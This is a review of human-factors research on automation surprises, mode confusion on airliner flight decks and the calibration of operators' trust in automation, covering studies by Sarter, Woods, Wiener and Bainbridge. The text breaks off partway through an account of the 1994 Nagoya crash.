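# Automation surprises and trust in automation: mode confusion on the flight deck and miscalibrated reliance

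## What supervising automation involves, and the terms used

An automation surprise occurs when an automated system does something its human supervisor did not expect, or fails to do something the supervisor was counting on. Most of the early evidence comes from airline cockpits, where Nadine Sarter, David Woods and Charles Billings described the problem in the 1990s. Related research examines what makes people trust automation and whether they trust it about as much as it deserves. Peter Hancock and colleagues later pooled many experiments from this research.

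An airliner is cruising, and its crew has programmed the descent into a computer, which has calculated where the aircraft should start down, a point called the top of descent. The aircraft reaches that point but stays level, although nothing has failed. The airspeed begins to drop, and the pilots have to work out why they are not descending. The altitude selector, on a separate panel, still shows the cruise altitude because nobody lowered it. Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, collected this surprise from Boeing 737-300 pilots. On that aircraft, a programmed descent begins only if the crew has first selected a lower altitude on the panel, and some of the pilots had not realised that the panel setting overrides the programmed one.

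The computer is part of the flight management system, which helps with planning and navigation and can automatically fly the aircraft along a path. Each pilot has a control display unit, a keyboard and small screen used to enter the route and page through flight data. The two pilots share the mode control panel, which has knobs for airspeed, heading, altitude and vertical speed, and controls for turning on automatic modes.

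Pilots can direct the automation by programming a path or dialling in a target. To program a path, a pilot enters a sequence of targets and then engages vertical navigation, lateral navigation or both. The system works through the sequence with no further input, which suits cruise, where plans tend to hold. To dial in a target, the pilot sets one value on the panel, such as a heading, and activates the matching mode. The system captures that value and holds it until the pilot changes it, which suits the busy airspace near an airport, where controllers keep changing their instructions. The altitude set on the panel also limits programmed climbs and descents as a protection, so it can prevent a descent that the crew has programmed correctly.

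To find out what the system is doing, pilots look at the flight mode annunciations, which are short labels on the attitude director indicator, the display of the aircraft's pitch and bank. They show which modes are active, which are armed (ready to take over when some condition is met), and what the autopilot and automatic throttles are doing. A separate map display shows the programmed route. To know whether the descent will start, a pilot therefore has to combine the map, the annunciations and the number in the altitude window, and remember the rule that connects them.

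Dialling in a single target is simpler, but a pilot can still select the wrong one without noticing. *Transition to Glass* (Wiener, Chute and Moses, 1999) reprints a confidential incident report from a pilot in training whose flight was cleared to cross a certain point at 24,000 feet. He decided to start down first and program the restriction on the way, but he selected 10,000 feet by mistake. He and the check airman supervising him then both looked down to work on the flight computer. When a controller asked for their altitude, they looked up, saw they were passing through 22,000 feet, and levelled off at 21,000. The automation was correctly descending towards the altitude he had selected, but both pilots were too occupied with programming to catch the mistake.

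### Modes, and losing track of them

Human-factors researchers use the term supervisory control for work in which a person sets goals for an automated system, watches it and intervenes, but does not control the process directly. A mode is a configuration of the system that determines how it behaves and how it interprets a given input. Systems have many modes because the variety is useful. For example, Sarter and Woods counted at least five ways of changing altitude with the flight management system, each suited to different circumstances. The pilot has to know all five, choose among them and remember which one is running.

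A mode error is an action taken in one mode that would be right in another. Early research on these errors dealt with devices such as word processors, which do nothing until the user presses a key. A typist who forgets the program's mode has to act before anything goes wrong, and usually sees the damage soon afterwards. Mode errors are harder to recover from in an aircraft, and Sarter and Woods illustrate the difference with the crash of an airliner short of the runway at Bangalore in 1990.

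That aircraft had a mode called open descent, in which the engines go to idle, the automation holds the selected speed by adjusting pitch, and programmed altitude constraints no longer apply. A pilot could activate it by selecting a lower altitude and then pulling the altitude knob, or by pulling the speed knob if the aircraft was already in a mode called expedite. Less obviously, once the aircraft came within 200 feet of its target altitude, it entered a capture phase in which selecting a lower altitude was enough to activate open descent. In Sarter and Woods's interpretation, the pilot did not know the aircraft was that close to its target, so he would have had no reason to expect his selection to change the mode and little reason to check the annunciations for a change. The crew discovered what had happened about ten seconds before impact, with the engines at idle and no time to recover.

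The change at Bangalore was an indirect mode change, meaning one the person did not directly command. Reaching a target, hitting a protection limit or the system's own logic can trigger one. Most are routine, as when an aircraft climbing to a selected altitude reaches it and switches to holding it. Others are more startling. A 737-300 set to climb or descend at a fixed rate will drop that mode if the rate pushes its airspeed out of range, and its vertical speed can then change sharply without anyone having touched a control. Because of indirect changes, a pilot can make a mistake by doing nothing when the aircraft has moved into a mode that calls for a response, whereas someone using a word processor has to do something wrong.

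The supervisor needs mode awareness, which means knowing which mode the automation is in, what it is doing and what it will do next. Mode confusion is a failure of this awareness, in which the supervisor believes one mode is active when another is. A crew can be confused for many minutes without realizing it. They are surprised later, when they discover that the automation is not behaving as they expected.

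Woods and Sarter (1998), in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, drew on surveys, incident reports and simulator studies and concluded that crews generally notice the mismatch from the aircraft's behaviour rather than from the displays. The aircraft flies past the top of descent, or through an altitude where it should have levelled off, and by then the crew has less time to recover. Woods and Sarter expect surprises to be most likely when the system acts without an immediately preceding instruction, the user's understanding of it has gaps, and it gives weak feedback about what it is doing and will do.

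Feedback can be weak even when no data is missing. In the case of the descent that never started, every relevant value was somewhere in the cockpit, but the cockpit lacked observability. Observability is how little mental work it takes to tell from the displays what the automation is doing and will do. After an accident, a reviewer can easily overlook the difference between available data and observability, because someone who knows the outcome can pick out the one number that would have explained the problem.

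### Trust, reliance and their mismatches

A supervisor can know exactly which mode is active and still rely on it too heavily or refuse to use it at all. The terms for describing this come from a different literature, whose central term, trust, has been variously defined as a belief, an attitude, an intention and a behaviour. After reviewing these definitions in *Trust in Automation*, Lee and See (2004) defined trust as the attitude that an agent, either a person or a machine, will help achieve one's goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Trust is therefore relevant only when something is at stake and the outcome depends on the agent.

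Reliance is the behaviour of using automation or following its advice. Trust influences reliance but does not fully determine it. An operator may trust an automatic controller but leave it off because engaging it takes more effort than the job justifies. Heavy workload or doubt about one's own skill can also affect reliance. An experimenter interested in both trust and reliance therefore has to measure them separately, for example by asking about trust in a questionnaire and recording how often people use the machine.

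Calibration is the match between a person's trust or reliance and what the system can do. Trust that exceeds the system's capabilities is overtrust, and trust that falls short of them is distrust. Lee and See also describe trust as having poor resolution if large differences in capability produce only small differences in trust. Trust has low specificity, in their terms, if the person trusts the automation as a whole without distinguishing between its functions. If a pilot trusts every mode of the flight management system equally because the two or three he uses daily work well, his trust has low specificity, even though its average level could look sensible.

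Parasuraman and Riley (1997) gave the resulting behaviour its standard names. Misuse is relying on automation when one should not, and disuse is failing to use it when it would help. Lee and See's examples of misuse include the cruise ship Royal Majesty, whose automated navigation malfunctioned and whose crew let the ship drift off course until it ran aground. For disuse, they cite paper mills where some operators rejected the automated controllers.

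Operators often have a good reason for disuse. Parasuraman and Riley blame mainly false alarms, and particularly designers who forget how rare the dangerous condition is. Suppose a fault is present on one check in a thousand. A detector that catches every fault, and gives a false alarm on only one per cent of healthy checks, will still produce about ten false alarms for each real one. An operator who learns that most of the alarms are false and starts ignoring them will also miss the real fault.

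Misuse, according to the same paper, can show up as failures of monitoring or as biased decisions. The monitoring failure is commonly called complacency, which means checking an automated system too little because it has usually worked. Automation bias is a decision error in which a person follows an automated cue despite contradictory evidence, or misses an event because no cue came, even though other available evidence showed it. A driver shows automation bias by following a navigation system into a closed road despite a sign saying it is closed. Both terms seem to blame the operator, but Parasuraman and Riley also define a fourth category, abuse, in which designers and managers automate functions without due regard for the consequences for human performance, leaving the operator with whatever tasks were not automated.

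### Two earlier observations

In *Ironies of Automation*, a much-cited paper about process plants, Bainbridge (1983) pointed out that a designer who regards operators as unreliable and tries to eliminate them still leaves them the tasks the designer does not know how to automate. Automating the easy part of a job can make the hard part harder, because the operator has had less practice.

She argues that manual skill fades without use, especially the sense of how much to adjust and when. An experienced operator moves a process smoothly to a new level with a few actions, while a novice makes it swing back and forth around the target. After years of monitoring, the experienced operator can end up controlling the process like a novice. Knowledge fades too, because people recall most easily what they recall often. Operators who controlled by hand might arrive a quarter to half an hour before their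 shift to get a feel for the current state of the plant, but someone who takes over from automation in an emergency starts with almost none. Emergencies also require unusual actions, so the operator should be more skilled than average at that moment.

Monitoring an automated system is also difficult. Bainbridge cites vigilance studies in which even highly motivated people could not maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happened. An alarm can take over the monitoring, but then someone has to notice when the alarm stops working. Automatic control can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it until it no longer can. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need manual intervention, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

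The paper reports no experiment and does not establish how large these effects are in a given plant, but others have found its reasoning sound enough to extend. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) applies the same idea to training and procedures, which tend to treat variation in human performance as a liability even though they would seldom work without it. Bainbridge had similarly noticed that plants train operators to follow instructions, then keep them on to supply intelligence in situations the instructions don't cover.

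The other observation came from Earl Wiener, a human-factors researcher at the University of Miami, who spent three years studying crews at two US airlines who flew the Boeing 757, then an advanced "glass cockpit" aircraft with computer-driven displays. In *Human factors of advanced technology (glass cockpit) transport aircraft*, Wiener (1989) reported that the pilots were generally enthusiastic but had mixed feelings about how automation affected workload and errors. He also asked them to agree or disagree with statements about the automation. As Sarter and Woods read his results, about 55% of the pilots with more than a year on the aircraft agreed that it still surprised them, but only about 20% agreed that there were modes and features they did not understand. On those figures, at least a third of the pilots reported surprises but no gap in their knowledge.

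The respondents were volunteers giving opinions, and their agreement that surprises still happen doesn't measure how often they happen or how much harm they do. But the attitudes persisted after the automation was no longer new. Hutchins, Holder and Hayward, in *Pilot Attitudes Toward Automation*, put many of the same statements to 757 and 767 pilots at another airline about a decade later and found "remarkable stability" in the answers. Pilots did become more comfortable with automation as they gained experience with it. Wiener and colleagues likewise found that pilots entering 757 training in the 1990s were more positive about automation than those in earlier field studies. They attributed this partly to the automation having proved itself and partly to good morale at the airline. Pilots' comfort shows that they trust the automation, but they can still be wrong about which mode it is in.

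Wiener summed up what pilots kept asking about cockpit automation in three questions: what is it doing, why did it do that, and what will it do next? The pilots were trained professionals, and the equipment was usually working as designed. This raises the research questions of why competent supervisors lose track of a working system, and why they rely on it too much or too little.

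## Boeing 737-300 pilots: the survey and the simulator experiment

Wiener's ratings showed that the automation still surprised many 757 pilots after a year on the aircraft, but not which events surprised them. To collect such events, Sarter and Woods asked 737-300 pilots to describe their surprises in detail and watched other pilots learn to fly the aircraft. They then designed a simulated flight around the difficulties they had found. They published the first two studies together in a journal in 1992 and the experiment in 1994. The 1993 NASA report contains all three.

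### What pilots reported

Sarter and Woods sent their questionnaire to 887 pilots at one airline, and 135 replied. The average respondent had flown about 7,700 hours, including 944 on the 737-300. In response to two statements taken from Wiener's survey, 67% agreed that the automation still did things that surprised them, and 45% agreed that the flight management system still had modes and features they did not understand.

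Sarter and Woods say these ratings basically replicate Wiener's. More pilots again reported surprises than gaps in their knowledge, but both percentages were higher than in Wiener's survey, and the percentage reporting gaps was more than double his. Prior experience with glass cockpits may explain part of the difference. Of the 104 respondents who had never flown one before the 737-300, 54% said there were modes they did not understand, compared with 11% of the 19 who had. Of those 19, 42% still reported surprises, compared with 72% of the others.

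Only 15% of the pilots replied, and those with a surprise to describe had more reason to do so. About 90 respondents agreed that the automation still surprised them. The figure for the whole group could be anywhere from 10%, if every pilot who didn't reply would have disagreed, to 95%, if they would all have agreed. We therefore can't tell from the survey how common surprises were, even at this one airline.

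Ratings also reflect what pilots commonly believe, whether or not they have experienced it. *Rethinking Pilot Attitudes toward Automation*, a later paper from the group that repeated Wiener's survey in the late 1990s, reports interviews with pilots who were starting Airbus A320 training. None had yet flown the aircraft, but they already expected its modes to be confusing, and those with no experience of automated aircraft voiced the same concerns as those with some. The researchers used these shared expectations to predict which survey statements would split pilots into two camps and which would draw broadly similar answers. Nine of their ten predictions were correct, including those for the two statements that Sarter and Woods used. This is less impressive because the researchers had already studied the survey answers. Even so, a pilot who agrees that automation is surprising could be repeating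 a common view in the profession.

Some respondents may also give the answer they think they should. When Hutchins and colleagues asked pilots whether they always consulted the mode annunciations, several admitted that they didn't and wrote in the margin that they knew they were supposed to. Other pilots who didn't always consult them may have ticked "agree".

The written descriptions are more informative than the ratings because pilots had to say what the aircraft did and in what circumstances. Vertical navigation attracted the most complaints. Thirty-eight reports concerned its logic and calculations: 25 were from pilots who could not picture the path the computer had calculated, nine were about descents that failed to start, and four were about abrupt control. Another eight were about the speed descent, a type of programmed descent whose targets and protections pilots found obscure.

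A descent can fail to start even when the pilots have lowered the altitude on the panel. In one case, controllers had told the crew to level off at 29,000 feet instead of the planned 31,000, and the crew had not corrected the cruise altitude in the flight computer. The aircraft passed the top of descent and stayed level while its speed fell from 280 to 190 knots. Once the pilots worked out the cause and started down, the aircraft descended at 6,000 feet a minute to get back to its programmed path. It reached its maximum speed and set off an alert at air traffic control.

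Another 54 reports were about entering data. Most of these problems arose because the airline was using three slightly different versions of the software, which required different formats for an altitude restriction. An entry that one version accepted would produce the message "Invalid Entry" on another, with no hint about the right format. Pilots often ran into this when they were short of time, and it contributed to some altitude violations. These reports probably reflect one airline's fleet more than automation in general.

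Nine reports concerned data that the computer did not carry over from one page to another. For example, if a crew reduced the cruising speed on the cruise page, the descent page kept the old speed. At the top of descent, the aircraft would then speed up when the pilots expected it to slow down. In ten other reports, pilots described losing track of which target was active, because a programmed target may be several pages deep in the computer, while one set on the panel is always visible.

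Sarter and Woods counted the descriptions pilots chose to write and left out any problem that only one pilot mentioned, so the counts do not show how often these problems happened per flight.

### From vertical speed to level change

Indirect mode changes accounted for 28 reports. Most involved the 737-300 switching from vertical speed mode to level change mode, which holds a selected airspeed on the way to a new altitude. The numbers in the following example are illustrative.

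1. A pilot selects a climb of 3,000 feet a minute in vertical speed mode. The autopilot adjusts the aircraft's pitch to hold that rate, and the autothrottle, which moves the thrust levers automatically, adjusts the thrust to hold the airspeed.
2. The aircraft gets higher and the engines can no longer sustain both. With thrust at its limit, the aircraft keeps climbing at 3,000 feet a minute but loses speed.
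3. The airspeed drops out of its permitted range. To protect the aircraft, the system switches to level change mode, which uses pitch to control airspeed instead of climb rate.
4. The nose drops and the aircraft regains speed. Its climb rate falls to whatever the available thrust allows, perhaps 1,000 feet a minute.

The aircraft is still heading for the right altitude at a safe speed, so the protection has worked as designed. But a pilot counting on 3,000 feet a minute to meet an altitude restriction may now miss that restriction. The annunciations change when the mode does, but according to Sarter and Woods, the reports suggest that pilots found such changes hard to track on their displays.

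### Watching pilots in training

Pilots forget some surprises, and a questionnaire cannot show how a misunderstanding arose. Sarter therefore observed 15 simulator sessions in which ten crews were learning to fly the 737-300. Each three-hour session covered a complete flight. The instructors often stopped to ask and answer questions, so she could hear pilots explain their actions.

The pilots learned the basics quickly. In the early sessions, they struggled with tasks such as finding the right page or entering data in the right format. By the last three sessions, nearly all of those problems had gone, and their mistakes and questions were about how the parts of the system worked together. They had trouble with indirect mode changes, leaving approach mode, picturing the calculated descent and choosing among several ways to do the same job. Line pilots had listed the same difficulties in the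 survey.

The sessions also suggested where the gaps came from. Sarter and Woods describe the training as a set of "recipes" for particular tasks, which pilots could follow without knowing why they worked. Some pilots knew the facts but could not use them, a problem educational psychologists call inert knowledge. One could describe what the autothrottle does in a normal takeoff but had difficulty working out what it would do in an aborted one.

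Pairing pilots with different backgrounds made matters worse. In six of the ten crews, one pilot had flown a glass cockpit and the other had not. The experienced pilot often had to wait while the other went over the basics, and the newcomer sometimes kept questions to himself because he felt he was slowing things down.

### The simulated flight

Sarter and Woods then recruited 20 airline pilots as paid volunteers. Fourteen already flew the 737-300 in airline service and averaged about 1,000 hours in glass cockpits. The other six were about to finish the simulator part of their transition training and had no glass-cockpit hours. Each pilot flew from Los Angeles to San Francisco in a fixed-base trainer designed for teaching the flight management system. An instructor in the other seat acted as the second pilot and air traffic control, and an observer behind them took notes and introduced failures.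 The flight took about an hour because the simulator ran faster during quiet stretches.

The experimenters built probes into the simulated flight, based on the difficulties found in the first two studies. Some were tasks, such as rejoining the programmed route after controllers had sent the aircraft off it, and others were questions about hypothetical events. The experimenters asked most of the questions during quiet periods while the simulation kept running, so pilots answered in the cockpit with the displays in front of them. The observer recorded each pilot's actions on a sheet that already listed the likely ones. Sarter and Woods did not record video because they thought pilots and their unions would be unlikely to accept it, so nobody else could check the scoring afterwards.

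Just before takeoff, the pilots had to say how they would abandon it at 40 knots with the autothrottle on. The right answer depends on how the autothrottle behaves as the aircraft gathers speed:

1. The pilot pushes the thrust levers part of the way forward and presses a button on them to engage takeoff mode.
2. The autothrottle moves the levers the rest of the way to takeoff thrust. The annunciation reads N1, the name of the engine speed that the autothrottle is using as its target.
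3. At 64 knots, the annunciation changes to THR HOLD. The autothrottle gives up control of the levers, and from then on they stay where the pilot puts them.

At 40 knots, the autothrottle is still driving the levers. If the pilot pulls them back and lets go, they will advance again to takeoff thrust while he is trying to stop. He has to disconnect the autothrottle to prevent this.

Sixteen of the 20 pilots said they would pull the levers back, use reverse thrust and brake, and did not mention the autothrottle. Their answer is a mode error because it suits the mode that the aircraft would enter a few seconds later, above 64 knots, when the levers would have stayed back. When the experimenters asked specifically about the autothrottle, three of the 16 realised what they had missed, and two were unsure and suggested holding the levers back by hand. The other four pilots included disconnecting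 the autothrottle in their first answer, but one of them thought this was just standard procedure and did not know what would happen if it stayed connected.

None of the pilots abandoned a takeoff, however; they only described what they would do. During a real one, a pilot with his hand on the levers might feel them start to move and hold them. Sarter and Woods doubt that this would happen reliably, since a pilot who doesn't expect the levers to advance has no reason to keep hold of them. That is plausible, but their experiment tested only whether pilots knew about the problem.

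Another question concerned approach mode, which flies the aircraft down to the runway along two radio beams, the localizer for direction and the glideslope for descent. Once the system has captured both, a pilot can leave the mode only by pressing the go-around buttons on the thrust levers, retuning the navigation radio, or switching off both the autopilot and the two flight directors, which display steering guidance. Selecting a new heading or altitude mode does not work. Six pilots in the survey had reported being unable to get out of approach mode. In one case, controllers had suddenly told a crew to stop descending and turn 90 degrees left. The crew tried altitude hold and heading select, but neither would engage, and they finally switched off all the automatic flight systems.

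Only three of the 20 pilots could name all three methods. A pilot needs only one, but seven knew none. Another seven named at least one method that works and at least one that doesn't, such as pressing the approach button a second time. If a controller were turning the aircraft to avoid a collision, these pilots could waste time on a method that doesn't work.

The experimenters also failed the glideslope signal at about 3,000 feet. On the 737-300, the glideslope indicator and the steering bars then disappeared from the main attitude display, and a warning flag appeared only on the standby instrument. The aircraft kept descending at the same rate. Some pilots took several minutes to realise that anything was wrong. The observer did not time them, but an aircraft on a typical approach takes only about four minutes to reach the ground from that height. Sarter and Woods concluded that removing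 a symbol is a poor way to indicate a failure. Of all their probes, this one gives the most direct evidence of weak feedback, because these pilots were slow to notice the failure even though they were looking at the display.

| Probe | Pilots who failed it |
|---|---|
| Mention disconnecting the autothrottle when abandoning a takeoff at 40 knots | 16 of 20 |
| Predict both main annunciations during takeoff (N1 and THR HOLD) | 15 of 20 |
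| Give the height below which go-around mode, used to abandon a landing, is available | 15 of 20 |
| Name all three ways out of approach mode | 17 of 20 |
| Explain what happens if the climb rate is excessive in vertical speed mode | 11 of 20 |
| Explain how the system controls speed in a programmed path descent | 11 of 20 |
| Explain how it controls speed in a programmed speed descent | 12 of 20 |
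| Lower the altitude on the panel before engaging approach mode | 8 of 20 |
| Describe the effects of losing the glideslope below 1,500 feet | 11 of 13 |

The last row gives 13 pilots because the percentages Sarter and Woods report for the glideslope questions fit that number but not 20. The approach-mode probe in the row above tested what pilots did rather than what they knew. Eight pilots engaged approach mode without first selecting a lower altitude, and were surprised by the automation when the aircraft did not descend.

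The same pilots handled routine tasks well. Fewer than six had any difficulty changing a route, building a holding pattern, setting up an instrument approach or entering altitude restrictions. Line experience helped with some tasks. Five of the six trainees forgot at least once to engage a mode after entering new targets, compared with two of the 14 experienced pilots. All six trainees and five of the experienced pilots failed the question about excessive climb rates. Sarter and Woods found major differences between the groups on only three tasks, so experience had apparently not closed most of the gaps in pilots' knowledge.

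One reason may be that experienced pilots had learned to avoid the parts they did not understand. Early in the flight, controllers asked for a course outbound along a radial, a line running out from a radio beacon at a given bearing. Lateral navigation always flies towards a waypoint, and the programmed route had none on that line, so the pilot had to create one to use it. Half the experienced pilots had trouble doing this. But 13 of the 14 would normally have chosen a simpler mode on the panel, which was quicker and did not require them to look down at the keyboard while the aircraft was low. This was sensible, but it gave them few chances to discover what they did not know about lateral navigation.

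Sarter and Woods also say that the trainees tended to use the highest level of automation whatever the situation, but their figures do not support this. Most of the trainees chose lateral navigation for the radial, but all six chose a simpler panel mode for a climb to 5,000 feet, and five did so for an unexpected descent from 29,000 feet. Most of the experienced pilots instead programmed that descent, explaining that at such a height they had time. The figures do support the more modest claim that experienced pilots took more account of altitude and available time when they chose a mode.

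### What the experiment can support

Sarter and Woods concluded that pilots could operate the system in standard situations but had gaps in their understanding that showed up in unusual, time-critical ones. They attributed the pilots' difficulties to these gaps combined with weak feedback. If the displays do not show clearly what the automation is doing, a pilot can misunderstand it for years without seeing any evidence of the mistake. The situations that would expose the mistake are also rare, and a pilot who feels unsure can usually switch to a familiar mode.

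Sarter and Woods suspected that pilots were unaware of the gaps in their knowledge. After the flight, one participant remarked, "I never knew that I did not know this." Sarter and Woods also point out that the pilots made more errors, and more serious ones, than the survey answers would suggest. This comparison is loose, because the survey covered a different group and nobody asked the 20 pilots to rate their own knowledge before testing it. Pilots may well have been overconfident, but a proper test would need to compare the same pilots' self-ratings with their results.

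The experiment is convincing evidence that trained pilots, including some with long experience on the aircraft, could lack knowledge they would need in an emergency. It is much less useful for estimating how many lack it. Sixteen failures out of 20 is 80%, but the usual 95% interval for such a small sample runs from about 56% to 94%, even if the volunteers were typical of 737-300 pilots. The experimenters also chose the probes because other pilots had already had trouble with them, so the failure rates are a poor guide to ordinary flights.

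The experiment cannot separate the causes that Sarter and Woods propose, because all the pilots used the same displays and none received a different kind of training. The question about abandoning a takeoff came before the aircraft had moved, so a wrong answer reveals a gap in knowledge but not whether the displays would have helped. No one flew similar emergencies in an older cockpit, which might have exposed just as many gaps of a different kind. The two groups of pilots differed in total flying time as well as in glass-cockpit experience, and one group had only six members.

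The claim about time-critical situations also goes somewhat beyond what the experiment tested. The experimenters told pilots not to hurry and asked many of the questions when the pilots had little else to do. Pilots who could not find the answer in those conditions would hardly do better under pressure, so the experiment may understate the problem, but it did not measure how much worse they would do.

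In a later and larger study, *Understanding Pilots' Explanations of Automation Surprises*, Mauro, Loukopoulou and Trippe asked 202 airline pilots to explain five events in which the automation behaved unexpectedly. Between 19% and 86% gave a complete and correct explanation, depending on the event. The gaps in understanding evidently extend beyond the 20 volunteers on one type of aircraft, but the wide range means that a pilot's failure to explain one mode is a poor guide to how well that pilot understands the others.

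## Airbus A320 pilots and the account of surprise as failed coordination

On a simple device, a mode error is an error of commission, meaning that the user does the wrong thing. Aviation Today's *Reducing Mode Errors Through Design* (2005) gives the example of someone who presses the power button on a universal remote to turn on the DVD player but turns off the television instead.

Sarter and Woods argued in *How in the World Did We Ever Get into That Mode?* (1995) that the classic idea of mode error was too narrow for automation that changes mode by itself. The person supervising it can also fail to notice a change and step in, and they considered this error of omission just as important.

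Sarter and Woods traced the problem to changes in automation. Early automated systems had few modes, showed the current one in a single place and responded only to operator input. Later designs offered several modes for the same function and spread the mode indications over several displays. The delay between an instruction and its effect also grew. A pilot who enters a wrong waypoint before leaving the gate may not see the effect until hours into the flight.

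Pilots can't watch the mode annunciations for a whole flight, so they have to predict when a change is due and look then. This is harder with two pilots, because either can change a setting, and experienced pilots often use the system differently. The effect of one pilot's input may also depend on something the other entered earlier.

Sarter and Woods also reinterpreted a mistake from their 737-300 experiment, in which pilots entered a new target but forgot to engage the mode that would fly to it. They suggested that the pilots were treating the automation like a human colleague, who would understand on hearing a new altitude that he was supposed to go there. They had earlier offered a more mundane explanation, that pilots type the target on one panel and engage the mode on another. We can't tell from the experiment which explanation is right, but the idea of the automation as a poor colleague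 became central to their later work.

### The same questions on a different aircraft

The early studies all covered glass cockpits built on a similar philosophy, so the problems could have been specific to those designs. The Airbus A320 provided a way to test this because its automation could do more without instructions and had more authority to act on the aircraft or limit what the pilot could make it do.

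It also gave pilots less to see and feel, because the A320's thrust levers stay still when the automation changes the thrust. The *British Airways Airbus A320 Pilots' Autothrust Survey* (1991) found that pilots saw advantages in fixed levers for engaging the system and selecting standard power settings, but thought moving levers were better for disengaging it and gave better information.

For *Team play with a powerful and independent agent*, Woods and Sarter (1997) collected descriptions of automation surprises from A320 pilots, much as they had done for the 737-300. They also asked the pilots how they monitored the automation and what they thought of the flight controls. Woods and Sarter regarded poor mode awareness as a symptom of a mismatch between people and machines. If so, changing the machine should change the frequency and kind of problems, which there would be no reason to expect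 if the problem were simply too few careful pilots.

This collection has the same limits as the 737-300 survey. The pilots' attitudes in particular may have little to do with flying the aircraft, since UC San Diego's *A Longitudinal Study of Automation Skill Acquisition in the Airbus A320 Aircraft* found that hands-on experience only slightly influenced what pilots thought of automation.

Performance is harder to study. One method is to stop a simulation at random moments, blank the displays and ask the pilot what is going on. Sarter and Woods objected that the pilot can learn from the question what is relevant, which he might not have realised in flight. They preferred to build in events that would draw a visible response from a pilot who noticed them. But a pilot may do the right thing just because he thinks it is standard procedure. Asking pilots afterwards why they acted as they did can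 catch some of these cases.

The second A320 study, Sarter and Woods (2000), also titled *Team play with a powerful and independent agent*, used a full-mission simulation, which reproduces a complete flight. Mode errors and automation surprises still occurred. The A320 also seemed to add more situations in which pilots could intervene too late, or not at all, when the automation did something undesirable. Sarter and Woods thought this was possibly because the A320's automation was more autonomous and more tightly coupled, meaning that a change in one part had more effects elsewhere.

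The finding that surprises persisted is better supported than the shift towards missed interventions, since a few clear cases are enough to establish it. The shift is inferred from a comparison between aircraft, and this simulation covered only the A320. The 737-300 experiment used a different flight and relied heavily on questions, so some of the difference could come from the method. Sarter and Woods worded their claim about the shift cautiously, and I would not read more into it than they did.

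*Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation* (Olson, 2001), a broader review written at a US Air Force staff college, similarly concluded that automation had reduced errors of commission and increased errors of omission. This is partly because pilots of highly automated aircraft have moved from scanning all the instruments to checking the particular indications they expect to change.

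Olson gives an example of how this goes wrong. A crew has programmed the altitude restrictions for an approach when a controller assigns a different runway. When the pilots enter the new runway, some flight computers also delete every altitude restriction, because the old ones may no longer apply. The pilots check the runway because they expected it to change, but they often don't check the restrictions, and the aircraft can then descend with no restrictions programmed.

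### Three conditions for a surprise

Sarter, Woods and Billings brought this work together in a handbook chapter, *Automation surprises* (1997), and Woods and Sarter developed the account in their 1998 report for NASA. They describe a surprise as the end of a process that starts with a misunderstanding, such as a wrong entry or an indirect mode change that the crew missed.

The three conditions that Woods and Sarter think make surprises most likely also make each other worse. When the automation changes what it is doing without an immediately preceding instruction, the pilot has no particular reason to look at the displays. If there is a gap in his mental model, his working idea of how the system behaves, he won't predict the change, and if feedback is weak, he is unlikely to notice it by chance.

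The first condition, that the automation acts unprompted, covers these cases only if read loosely. At Bangalore, the pilot had just selected a lower altitude, and that selection activated open descent. The crew who changed the runway had also just given an instruction, and in both cases the instruction had an effect the pilots did not intend. Surprises can also occur when the automation does nothing, as when a 737-300 flies past the top of descent. The three conditions are probably best read as describing where the risk is highest, which is all that Woods and Sarter claim. Even this is an inference from collected cases, since none of the studies varied the conditions separately to see whether the combination is worse than its parts.

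The finding that crews usually detect a mismatch from the aircraft's behaviour also calls for caution. A pilot who spots an unexpected annunciation and corrects the problem within seconds may not consider the event a surprise or report it. Surveys and incident reports will therefore overrepresent mismatches that the displays failed to reveal. Simulator studies are less prone to this bias because an observer can also see the quick corrections. Late detection is dangerous however common it is, because the aircraft is already off its intended path when recovery begins.

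### Seeing what the automation is doing

Woods and Sarter stress better observability more than any other remedy. Observability depends on the observer and the situation as well as on the display. A number that is easy to interpret during cruise can be useless during a busy approach, when the pilot has to remember that it exists, find it and combine it with two others.

The flight computer makes this worse because its small screen shows only a fraction of its contents at a time. A pilot has to realise that he needs a piece of information and then remember which page it is on. Olson cites a simulator study in which nearly 25% of the pilots who opened the right page still missed the error. The page was cluttered with similar-looking numbers.

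Woods and Sarter propose a stricter test, which is whether a display helps people notice things they were not looking for or expecting. They think the mode annunciations fail it. As one pilot told them, "changes can always sneak in unless you stare at it." They also think telling pilots to look harder does not help much, because the advice only works once a pilot has decided to look.

The map display does better, because a pilot can see a wrong turn coming at a glance. Woods and Sarter thought the vertical path had no adequate equivalent at the time, and the 737-300 pilots had complained most about vertical navigation. Woods and Sarter proposed displays that would draw attention to changes, show what should happen next and let the pilot recognise a pattern without reading each value. They did not test this proposal in the report.

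### Silent compensation and accidents that go sour

Bainbridge had warned that automatic control can hide a developing fault. Woods and Sarter describe how this happens in an aircraft when ice or engine trouble gives one wing less lift than the other. The autopilot corrects for the difference and keeps the wings level. As the imbalance grows, the autopilot corrects more, but the aircraft still flies straight and the pilots have little reason to worry. When the autopilot can no longer compensate, the pilots suddenly have to control an aircraft that is already badly out of balance, and they may not know why.

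A human pilot in the same position would mention that the aircraft was getting hard to hold, or his colleague would see him straining. Designing a substitute for these cues is difficult because an alarm with a fixed threshold tends to sound too early or too late, and a sound that plays whenever the automation makes a correction would soon become a nuisance. Woods and Sarter suggest feedback that builds gradually as the automation approaches its limits, but someone must decide what counts as extreme in each situation.

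Pilots have continued to worry about these handovers. AINonline's *Pilots Speak Out on Automation in EASA Survey* (2013) describes a European Aviation Safety Agency survey that drew 151 replies. Of the respondents, 72% agreed that it is difficult to regain control when the automation reaches its operational limits before disconnecting, and 68% thought the tasks pilots then face could be beyond their capabilities. These opinions come from a small group and do not measure how often pilots fail to recover.

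A bad handover can turn a manageable problem into an accident. Woods and Sarter call the general pattern a "going sour" accident, an idea Woods and other colleagues had developed while studying operating room incidents. It starts with a minor problem from which the crew could recover. A series of small mistakes and misunderstandings between the people and the automation then turns it into an emergency.

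The crash of an Airbus A300-600 at Nagoya in April 1994, as Olson describes it, fits this pattern:

1. During the approach, the copilot accidentally engaged go-around mode, which is meant for abandoning a landing.
2. The automation began to climb, using the pitch trim to raise the nose.
3. The pilots still intended to land and pushed the nose down with the elevator, a separate control surface. On that version of the autopilot, pushing against it did not override it.
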